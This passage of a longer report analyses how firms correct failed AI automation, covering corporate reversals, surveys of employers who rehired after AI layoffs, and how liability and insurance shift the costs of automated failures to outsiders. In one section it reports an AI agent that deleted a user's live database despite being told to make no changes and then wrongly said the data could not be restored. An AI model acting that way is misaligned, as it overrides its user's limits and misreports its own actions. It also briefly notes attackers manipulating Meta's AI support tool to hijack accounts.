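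Nobody can calculate Ford's correction lag, because the company has not said when it began to rely too much on these systems. The results of the correction have also appeared at different times. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier, with 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles, according to DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study for First Time Since 2010*. But Politis' *Ford Brings Back Veteran Human Engineers After AI Quality Systems Underdeliver* reports that Ford set a record for recalls in 2025, some two years after the hiring began, and had issued 51 more by mid-2026. Recalls often involve cars built years earlier. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, expects them to fall but would not say when. An executive who judged the new engineers by the 2025 recall figures would have concluded,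 probably wrongly, that hiring them wasted money.

Even the survey result is hard to credit to the engineers alone, because in 2023 Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one executive, and over a few years it replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. The new leaders were readier to admit what had gone wrong, which is consistent with Levitt and March's work.

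Ford kept using automation. Rogelberg reports that the company has more than 1,000 AI cameras checking parts in 33 plants, and that the veterans run weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools. Il Sole 24 Ore reports more than 100,000 new AI-based tests. Ford says it runs vehicle software through hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios before the software reaches a car. Rosenholtz suspects that the veterans are only training their own replacements. That may be right, but Ford has not said the jobs are temporary.

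### The layoffs that Meta cancelled

Meta's case has received at least as much attention as Ford's, though it was barely a reversal. The main source is a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). In January 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior managers planned for AI agents to take over much of the staff's daily work, with smaller groups of people supervising them. They considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% in two rounds of layoffs, in May and November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second.

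TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans* turned the 60% into a share of the whole workforce. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta said it had never intended that, and that the most drastic scenarios applied to some teams and always allowed for moving people instead of dismissing them. But one human-resources executive had expected cuts at least as large as those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta shed roughly 25% of its staff.

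Meta abandoned a further restructuring but kept the first round of changes and went on spending heavily on AI. In that first round it laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 to AI projects, as NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reported. It later let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams and paused a programme that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents. But by June at least eleven units had reorganised into "pods" of three to five people, and Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg ruled out only "company-wide" layoffs, and only for "this year".

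It is not clear why Meta gave up the most aggressive part of the plan. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, writes that the technology did not deliver, but also that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Employees were furious, and the share who felt positive about the company in its internal survey fell from 74% to 55%. Some investors were asking what they were getting for the money. Zuckerberg admitted to "mistakes" in a June memo to staff, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026), and told a staff meeting in July that agents had not improved as fast as Meta had expected.

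Meta's internal figures are less damning than most reports suggest.

| Measure | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent on those incidents | +70% |

Meta was disappointed with a 36% rise in features because it had planned for much more, though most software companies would be pleased with that. Incidents rose 40%, so incidents per feature rose only about 3% (1.40/1.36). Total time spent on incidents rose 70%, so the time per incident rose about 21% (1.70/1.40). This might mean that faults in AI-written code are harder to trace, but it could just as well come from losing engineers with critical knowledge. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, talked to teams that had lost such engineers to data-labelling work, and some teams had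 shrunk by 30% to 40%.

Attackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from Obama's White House, by asking Meta's AI support tool to change the account's email address. The takeovers harmed account holders rather than Meta, which reported record revenue and profits throughout. Meta therefore changed its plan even though its profits had not fallen, and unhappy employees seem to have influenced the decision at least as much as the hijacked accounts did.

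### An agent that deleted a database

After a smaller failure, at a company with a handful of employees, both the customer and the supplier reacted. Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent and posting about it daily. Although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

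Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. Replit would separate the development database from the live one, make it easier to restore a project, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Software engineers had kept test and live data apart for decades, so Replit was adopting an established practice late. The separation is still a good remedy because it protects live data whatever makes the agent delete something, but it doesn't stop the agent from giving its user false information.

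Lemkin says he kept using Replit. The thousands of readers following his experiment must have helped to get the chief executive's attention. A small firm with no audience might have waited much longer for a response, or believed that its data was gone.

Amazon's change affected everyday work more. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that outages caused by Amazon's own AI agents jumped in its retail business, and that junior engineers then needed a senior colleague's approval for changes they had made with AI. The Pixel Pioneers' *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (2026) suggests more tentatively that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much. In either account, Amazon kept the agents but restricted the people using them. Because the rule applies to every later change, it is closer to lasting learning than repairing one fault would be. But it takes up senior engineers'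 time every day, so, like regular audits, it may be dropped after a year with few problems.

### Quick and slow corrections

The dates allow a rough comparison of how quickly the companies reversed course, although the starting points differ. The periods for Commonwealth Bank and Meta start with an announcement or a plan, and those for the factories start with an investment or the first production.

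| Company | Start | Change | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent deletes the database, July 2025 | New safeguards, July 2025 | Days |
| Commonwealth Bank | Job cuts announced, July 2025 | Bank drops them, August 2025 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Meta | Plan, January 2026 | Zuckerberg cancels the second round, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tesla | First Model 3s, July 2017 | Musk admits the mistake, April 2018 | 9 months |
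| Klarna | AI assistant, early 2024 | Return to hiring people, May 2025 | About 15 months |
| Adidas | Production in Ansbach, 2016–17 | Closure announced, November 2019 | 2 to 3 years |
| General Motors | Robot company, 1982 | Fewer robot orders, 1986 | About 4 years |
| Ford | Unknown | Hiring of veterans from about 2023 | Unknown |

In the quickest cases, someone who was not defending the original decision could see the failure and make it awkward to ignore. At Commonwealth Bank, it was the call-centre staff, who had a union and access to a tribunal. At Replit, it was a customer with a large following. Tesla's managers were defending their own decision, but they had set a public target and missed it every quarter.

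Still having the old way of working to return to also helped. The bank's 45 employees had not left, Lemkin's data was still recoverable, and Meta had not yet made the November cuts. These cases strengthen the argument for keeping some staff, at least until the automation has been through a busy season.

Ford was slow to correct its mistake for nearly the opposite reasons. The defects appeared in customers' cars long after the engineering decisions, many things other than AI could have caused them, and the people who might have recognised the pattern had gone. Klarna falls in between. Its customers must have known quite early that some answers were poor, but in the figures, a dissatisfied customer who gives up looks much like one whose problem the assistant has solved.

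I put little weight on a union or a tribunal as the reason a company reversed quickly, since only one of these companies had both. GM had a strong union throughout the 1980s and still installed the robots. A visible failure and available staff seem more important. They also fit the correction lag, since a visible failure is detected sooner and available staff make the reversal faster to carry out.

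Other companies' mistakes seem to have had little influence. Commonwealth Bank announced its cuts two months after Klarna's well-publicised change of mind, and Meta drew up its plan five months after the bank's apology. Meta's own history might also have given it reason for some caution. Gergely notes that after its 2022–23 layoffs, Meta hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount by 2025, although those layoffs were not about AI and the new employees may have had different skills.

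### The reversals that never make the news

These companies are all famous, and all of them commented publicly. A firm whose AI agent works well has no reversal to announce, and a firm that quietly rehires three people has no reason to announce it. Suppose 1,000 firms automate a department, 50 of them reverse the decision, and newspapers report five of the reversals. Readers would see the same five cases whether firms had made 60 mistakes and corrected most of them, or made 500 and corrected only a tenth. Surveys of employers about rehiring are better for estimating that share, whatever their other faults.

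The AI cases also look faster than the factory cases partly because AI is new. In December 2026, an assistant launched at the start of 2024 has been running for less than three years, so it cannot yet have a correction lag of four years. The companies that will take longest to discover a failure are missing from the cases because, as far as anyone knows, they are still satisfied with their AI. The same censoring distorts studies of offshoring.

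Executives have their own reasons for telling these stories. Siemiatkowski boasted about automation and then about human service while preparing to take Klarna public. Ford told reporters about its veterans the week it topped the quality survey. Meta followed its cancelled layoffs with an advertising campaign about "betting on people". The accounts may still be true, and Poon's admission did not flatter Ford. But companies look much better saying that they trusted AI too much and then rediscovered their people than admitting to bad management or a failed cost cut, so they will probably give this explanation more often than it is true.

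## Surveys of employers who rehired after AI layoffs

Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, writes that it is hard to know how often companies reverse job cuts they made because of AI. Published survey rates of rehiring range from about 5% to almost 70%, and news reports often misstate which group a percentage describes or present a forecast as a finding.

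### Three surveys of employers

Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports the highest rehiring rates. Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months (on 12–14 February 2026, according to Innovative Human Capital). More than three quarters of respondents said their organisation had cut jobs because of technology such as AI. Of the firms with AI layoffs, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the lost roles and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half.

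Careerminds' headings overstate the regret in its survey answers. It reports that nine in ten companies would rethink their AI layoffs, but about half of all respondents would make only selective changes, such as cutting different roles. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. In another heading, Careerminds states that 75% of organisations lost money on the layoffs, but only 30.9% said that rehiring had cost more than they had saved, and 42.4% broke even.

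Robert Half, a staffing company, surveyed more than 2,000 American hiring managers and has published its main result in two versions. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. *Navigating the AI era* reports the figure as 3 in 10 of those who had eliminated positions. If half of 2,000 managers had eliminated positions, 600 would have restored some under the first version and 300 under the second.

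The rehiring rate is probably a share of managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI, since Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, also reports it that way, at 32%. TechSpot reports 29% and treats it as a share of all the companies surveyed. The "three in 10" result that Fortune (2026) dates to April and the 32% that Hong dates to July probably come from the same survey, rather than showing a rise. TechSpot and IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* both give 44% for finance, and the managers' main reasons are almost identical.

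Managers could give several reasons for rehiring, and 40% said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, while 38% said AI needed more human checking than expected. But 39% said business had grown, and a firm that restores a job because it has more customers has not necessarily corrected a mistake.

Two further figures, often quoted together, come from Orgvue, which sells software for planning organisations. Its *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports a survey of 1,163 senior leaders in February and March 2025. In the survey, 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group, about 250 leaders or a fifth of the sample, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. These could include leaders who cut the right number of jobs but dismissed the wrong people. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction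 hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reported the answer as a stronger admission, that making the cuts at all was the wrong decision.

The other figure, 32%, comes from later Orgvue research. HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* gives it as the share of organisations that cut jobs in the hope of AI savings and then rehired staff. Dividing 32 by 55 does not give the share of bad decisions that firms have corrected, because the samples and years differ, and a firm can regret a layoff without rehiring anyone or rehire for other reasons.

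### The source of Forrester's 55%

Many reports credit the 55% to Forrester, a research firm. These include TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* and Recruiting News Network, which attributes the figure to a Forrester survey of leaders. The figure appears in Forrester's paid report on the future of work, which Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire* quotes, but the public summary, *Predictions 2026*, contains only a forecast.

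Forrester's 55% figure very probably came from Orgvue. The blog Can Robots Take My Job lists the figure from Forrester's report alongside the finding that 4 in 10 executives had shed workers to adopt AI. Orgvue had published figures of 55% and 39% about half a year earlier, and a second survey is unlikely to have reproduced both. The blog is a weak source, so this is not proof. If the blog is right, one survey has often been counted as two. ITPro, for example, cites Orgvue's results as further evidence of the regret that Forrester described.

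### Forecasts that look like findings

Gartner, another research firm, predicted in February 2026 that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles (Gartner, 2026). In October it predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost (Gartner, 2026). The first forecast is about companies and the second is about employees, so they could both be right if, say, half of the companies each took back 60% of the people they had dismissed.

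Forrester forecasts that firms will quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI. This is much bolder than Gartner's first forecast, which is about half of companies rather than half of layoffs. A company that lays off 100 people and rehires one counts fully towards Gartner's half but hardly at all towards Forrester's.

None of these forecasts is evidence that firms have corrected anything. Gartner's 50% forecast is especially easy to mistake for a survey result because the press release also describes a survey, whose main figure was 20%. The forecast will also be hard to check, because a job that returns under a new title looks like a new job in the firm's records.

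### Workers' answers and payroll records

SHL, which sells tests for assessing job candidates and staff, surveyed workers instead of employers. The online survey covered 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026 (SmarterArticles, *AI Rebounding*, 2026). Hong reports in Fortune that 19.1% of the American respondents said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had then asked them back. The article's headline misstates this as nearly 20% of the workers whom AI had replaced, but the figure is a share of all the American respondents.

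SHL's 19.1% figure is hard to believe if taken literally. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which economists surveyed 750 American finance chiefs and estimated that AI would remove about 502,000 of 125 million jobs in 2026. If 19.1% of those 125 million workers had lost a job to AI and been invited back, that would be about 24 million people. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted only about 176,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Many of SHL's respondents must have interpreted "replaced by AI" very loosely or answered carelessly. SmarterArticles also notes that SHL counted invitations, not completed returns.

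Payroll records avoid this problem. Visier, a staff-data company, examined the records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations. Its *Layoff Boomerangs* reports that 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, after just under six months on average. According to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, the data run from 2018 to 2024 and count returns within 15 months. They cover layoffs for every reason, mostly from before firms had AI agents. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that rehiring has recently increased, but Visier's records do not show whether AI is the cause.

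### Why the rates disagree

The rates differ partly because they are shares of different groups.

| Source | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | Firms with recent AI layoffs | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
| Robert Half | Hiring managers whose firms cut positions after adopting AI | About 30% added positions back |
| Orgvue, reported by HRTechEdge | Organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings | 32% rehired staff |
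| SHL, reported by Hong | All workers surveyed, American and British | 16% said their employer had asked them back |
| Visier | Everyone laid off, for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer |

A firm counts as having rehired if it takes back even one person. Suppose each laid-off employee has a 5.3% chance of returning, as in Visier's data, independently of the others. A firm that dismisses seven people then has a 1 − 0.947⁷ = 32% chance of rehiring at least one of them, and a firm that dismisses twenty has a 66% chance. Orgvue's finding that 32% of organisations rehired and Visier's finding that 5.3% of people returned could therefore describe the same behaviour. If so, firms may be reversing AI layoffs no more often than other layoffs. The employer surveys have no comparison group of firms that cut jobs for other reasons, so they can't be used to test this.

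Careerminds' rates are too high for this explanation. Part of the difference may be that Careerminds asked about refilled roles, including those filled by new people, while Visier counted only returning employees. Each firm may also have cut few people. In the finance chiefs' survey, 44% planned some AI-related cuts, but the total came to only 0.4% of jobs. If the firms planning cuts are of average size, they would cut about 0.9% of their staff on average, or nine people in a firm of 1,000. That firm would refill more than half of the roles by hiring five people.

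The sponsors' interests probably push the rates up. Careerminds, Robert Half, Orgvue and SHL all sell to firms worried about dismissing the wrong people, and Careerminds closes its report by recommending its own planning software. The answers may still be true, because a sponsor can get a striking number honestly by choosing which question to ask and which result to put in the headline. The finance chiefs' survey has no such sponsor, but it covers planned cuts rather than rehiring.

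### Quick reversals in a one-year survey

Careerminds found that firms rehired quickly. About 52% did so within six months and "a further" 18% within three, which presumably means 70% rehired within six months. Only 2.1% waited more than a year, but all the respondents had made layoffs in the previous twelve months, so few could have waited that long. The offshoring studies have the same censoring problem.

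For example, suppose firms eliminate 100 roles a month for a year and later refill every one, after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from zero to two years. Only a quarter of the delays are shorter than six months, and half are longer than a year. A researcher who surveys the firms at the end of the first year will find about 300 of the 1,200 roles refilled. About 75% of those will have taken less than six months to refill, and none more than a year. Slow firms could therefore produce almost the same pattern that Careerminds found.

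However, the firms in this example had refilled only a quarter of their roles by the time of the survey, while many of Careerminds' respondents reported refilling more than half. If those respondents answered accurately, some firms did rehire quickly.

Visier's data are better on this point because researchers can follow each person for the same 15 months. If returns were spread evenly over that period, the average time to return would be 7.5 months. The actual average was a little under six, so people who come back tend to come back early. One likely reason is that others find new jobs. A firm that takes two years to discover its mistake will usually have to hire somebody else, and Visier would not count that as a return.

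### Whether results guide the cuts

The market argument requires managers to act on what automation earns or costs them. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, which is more direct evidence on this than the rehiring figures. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same for companies with high returns from the technology as for those with small returns or worse results than before.

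If results guided the cuts, companies losing money on automation should have cut less than companies profiting from it. The nearly equal rates suggest that many decided on cuts before they knew the results, or for unrelated reasons. But the survey does not follow companies over time, so those with poor returns may have rehired later. Successful companies may also have kept staff to handle more work, which would bring the two rates closer even if managers were watching the results. A better test would follow both groups for two years and compare how many jobs each restored.

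Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders is more encouraging. Only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, and most had kept headcount steady while serving more customers. These firms may have been waiting to see how well the technology worked, or they may have needed all their staff because business was growing. Since four fifths of the leaders had made no AI-related cuts, the rehiring surveys probably describe a minority of firms that moved early.

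It is also unclear how many "AI layoffs" had much to do with AI. In Orgvue research described by HRTechEdge, 43% of organisations gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. Nearly 69% of HR leaders said organisations were using AI to support or justify wider changes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 4.5% of American layoffs in 2025, by Challenger's count. If a firm blames AI for a cut it made in a weak market and rehires when sales recover, it will look as if it has corrected a failed automation project. The surveys will also miss firms that hide AI's part in their layoffs.

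### Jobs that return at different pay or in another country

Employers that restore a job don't always give it back to the person who lost it. Forrester predicts that jobs will return abroad or at lower wages. TNW reported in its headline, as fact, that employers are paying returning workers less, but Forrester's prediction was about jobs, which may go to new people.

Visier found that pay rose by 5% for people who returned to their old employer, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. On a salary of $100,000, the difference is $3,000 a year, which is a small cost for correcting a serious mistake, although it excludes severance pay and the work lost in between. In SHL's survey, 51% of workers whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial rise, but that figure doesn't show what firms paid.

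Both patterns could occur in the same company. It might rehire an experienced manager at slightly higher pay and move forty support jobs to a cheaper country. A survey of employers could count all of these roles as refilled, while payroll records would show only the manager returning. The company would have corrected its reliance on AI but would not have returned to its earlier way of working, and it would now face the hidden costs of offshoring, which many manufacturers took years to notice.

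## Failures whose costs fall on people outside the firm

A firm that rehires staff after AI layoffs has usually noticed some loss of its own, such as overtime or departing customers. But when an automated system wrongly accuses someone of fraud or drives past a stopped school bus, most of the loss falls on people outside the firm. Economists call this an external cost. The firm may fully understand the failure and have no financial reason to correct it.

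### How large a share the firm has to bear

Suppose a lender automates its debt collection and saves €10 million a year. The system sometimes pursues people who owe nothing, and these mistakes are expected to cost the lender and everyone else a total of €40 million a year. Switching the system off would therefore save €30 million a year overall. But if the lender bears only 20% of the losses, its share is €8 million, so it still gains €2 million a year and keeps the system.

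The lender breaks even if it bears 10/40, or 25%, of the annual loss. At 30% it loses €12 million a year and would gain €2 million a year by going back to human collectors. If hiring and training them costs €12 million, it would take six years to recover that, and few managers would approve the switch. In general, with annual saving S, annual loss L, the firm's share of the loss a and switching cost K, the payback time is K/(aL − S).

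| Share of losses the lender bears | Its annual loss | Annual gain from reversing | Time to recover €12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €8 million | −€2 million | Never |
| 25% | €10 million | 0 | Never |
| 30% | €12 million | €2 million | 6 years |
| 40% | €16 million | €6 million | 2 years |
| 100% | €40 million | €30 million | About 5 months |

A local fix can be worthwhile at a much smaller share of the losses than a reversal would require. If the lender could prevent three quarters of the losses by spending €1 million a year on checking debts before sending demands, the check would pay for itself as long as the lender bore more than about 3.3% of the losses (1/30). So a firm that would never reverse its automation may still repair it if the repair is cheap.

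### How the losses come back

Liability is the most direct way to make a firm bear the losses it causes. In the example, other people bear €32 million a year. If they recover an eighth of that in court, the lender's share of the losses rises from 20% to 30%, and if they recover a quarter, it rises to 40%. Partial compensation can be enough to change the lender's decision, but even an eighth is a lot to recover when most victims never sue.

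In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the term "disappearing defendant problem" for cases where nobody brings the injurer to court. Somebody who receives a false demand for €150 will probably not hire a lawyer. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone prove that it was wrong. Victims do better when they can sue together. In May 2025 an American judge allowed a nationwide collective action for age discrimination against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, the applicant who brought the case, had first sued more than two years earlier.

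Concern for reputation disciplines a firm most when the people harmed are customers who can go elsewhere. Debtors do not choose who collects their debts, and the lender's borrowers may never hear about the false demands. Even customers who can leave may have agreed to limit their right to compensation, because many software contracts cap what the supplier owes at roughly what the customer paid in a year.

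Too much liability also does harm. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. People who would have benefited from those inventions were also worse off, but had no one to sue for the loss.

### Firms too small to pay

A court can award only what a firm has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. In Shavell's model, the right amount of care, x, minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss, x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. But an injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than L expects to lose only about p(x)y, and so takes too little care.

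Suppose a start-up's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a €50 million loss to other people. Better controls would cost €100,000 a year and halve that chance. They would prevent an expected loss of €500,000 a year, so the start-up should buy them. But if it has only €2 million in assets, the controls would save its owners just €20,000 a year.

The result depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever its agent causes harm, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so buying the controls frees it from liability.

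| Firm's assets | Saving from the controls under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it spend €100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €20,000 | €40,000 | No |
| €6 million | €60,000 | €120,000 | Only under negligence |
| €20 million | €200,000 | €400,000 | Yes |

The negligence rule works better for the middle firm, as Shavell proves more generally. But it depends on courts knowing which controls a careful firm would have bought. There is little agreement on that yet for AI agents, so a small firm may buy those controls and still lose in court.

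Firms can also make damages harder to collect. Some New York taxi owners borrowed heavily against their licences, sometimes after a court had found them liable, leaving little for the people they had injured.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could make firms pay for the risk before any accident, because managers would see the expected loss in their accounts every year as a premium. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. Fairly priced cover for the start-up's €50 million risk would cost €1 million a year, and 96% of that premium would pay for losses the start-up could not have paid itself.

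In Shavell's model, insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. An insurer can easily check that an agent has a spending limit, but will find it much harder to tell whether staff read the agent's error messages. Knight Capital received 97 error messages by email on the morning of its failure and did not act on them.

Shavell (2005) examines minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as remedies. An asset requirement keeps small firms out of a risky business, including some that would have done more good than harm. Compulsory insurance lets them in, but it weakens their incentive to take care when insurers can't observe how careful they are.

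Some insurers, by contrast, have been moving to exclude AI-related liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Other companies saw a market for AI cover, including the start-up Armilla, which in 2025 began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected.

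Excluding AI from insurance affects rich and poor firms differently. A bank with this exclusion has to pay for its agent's mistakes itself, which might make it more careful. A start-up with the same exclusion still has almost nothing to lose, and the people its agent harms can no longer claim on its insurance. Managers at both firms can no longer use premiums to tell which ways of using an agent are riskier.

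### Liability law in 2025 and 2026

Courts have mostly held owners responsible for their AI systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. This rule helps victims, but Air Canada had to pay only about C$800. A large company could lose many such cases and still save money with its chatbot.

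In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive covers only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not compensate a shop for lost sales or an applicant for a lost job.

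### Harm that money cannot undo

Even full compensation comes after the harm is done, and some harm is permanent. As the first section explained, Acemoglu and Lensman argue that firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage and some sectors cannot switch back. They also find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is because a sector that cannot switch back suffers more from a powerful technology than from a weak one, so it is worth waiting longer to find out whether the technology is safe. A firm that keeps the gains and passes on most of the damage will instead conclude that it should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

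The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with productivity, which seems right for cyber attacks but not for every failure. For example, a collection agent that gets better at its job might make fewer false demands.

### Horizon and the subpostmasters

The two best-documented cases of failures that harmed people outside the organisation come from public bodies. They can show how long a failure lasts when the organisation loses little by it and the victims have to force the correction. Because public bodies don't face ordinary market pressure, these cases are no guide to how fast a firm that is losing customers will react.

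In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a Fujitsu subsidiary. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall in their accounts. When faults in Horizon created false shortfalls, the Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters, so it could gain financially from the faults. It also prosecuted many of those who could not explain where the money had gone, and by 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 of them.

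| Date | Event | Approximate years since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The Post Office begins installing Horizon | 0 |
| May 2009 | Computer Weekly publishes the stories of seven subpostmasters | 10 |
| July 2013 | A barrister warns the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to disclose known faults | 14 |
| 2015 | Prosecutions based on Horizon have stopped | 16 |
| December 2019 | The High Court finds that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls | 20 |
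| May 2024 | Parliament quashes hundreds of convictions | 25 |

Detecting the problem took very little of this time. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office kept insisting that its data was accurate. Attributing the failures to Horizon took about twenty years, and happened only because a court imposed that conclusion.

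Subpostmasters had great difficulty proving that Horizon had caused their shortfalls. Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in legal costs. The Post Office had told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, so each had little reason to look for others with the same problem.

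Eventually, 555 subpostmasters sued together, with money from a firm that finances lawsuits. The Post Office settled with them for £57.75 million just before the 2019 judgment, and most of that went on legal and funding costs. The government did not move to clear everyone else by legislation until a television drama prompted it to in January 2024. The inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

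### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched its MiDAS system in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If they differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could rule the claim fraudulent without human involvement. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

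The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud decisions that MiDAS had made on its own up to August 2015, and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 fraud findings were false. Involving staff seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. They could still find fraud merely because the records differed and nobody had replied.

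Lawyers for the claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped the fully automatic decisions in August, 22 months after the launch, and state auditors published critical reports the next year. Michigan refunded about $21 million in 2017. Claimants who wanted damages for bankruptcies and ruined credit had to take the case to the state's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that they could sue. A court approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch.

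The harmful practice ended much sooner in Michigan than in Britain, though both organisations were collecting money from their mistakes. One likely reason is that the Michigan claimants could challenge the procedure itself. They only had to show that the state was using a computer to accuse people without a proper hearing, whereas each subpostmaster had to show that a particular shortfall was false. People may be able to challenge a firm's AI agent in the same way if it applies one visible rule to everyone.

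Payment was slow in both cases, and people affected by Canada's Phoenix payroll system were also still waiting for their money long after the failure was common knowledge. Even when an organisation stops causing harm within months, its victims can bear the loss for another decade.

### CrowdStrike, 2024

Private suppliers can also leave other people with most of a loss. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that runs deep inside customers' computers and updates itself automatically. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a data file that made the software look for 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart to receive the corrected version, so customers' staff had to repair them by hand.

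The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. Hospitals postponed operations, and their patients had no contract with CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike's contracts capped its liability, and its lawyers argued that Delta could recover only single-digit millions of dollars. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a cap. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on Delta's own systems, since other airlines had resumed normal flights much sooner. That defence may be partly right, so the loss is difficult to divide even though everyone agrees on what started it.

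CrowdStrike gave customers discounts and extra products that reduced its revenue by tens of millions of dollars, but it kept about 97% of its subscription business. Its share price fell by more than a third in two weeks and recovered nearly all of that by the end of the year. If the outage eventually costs CrowdStrike $200 million, that will be less than 4% of the losses Parametrix estimated.

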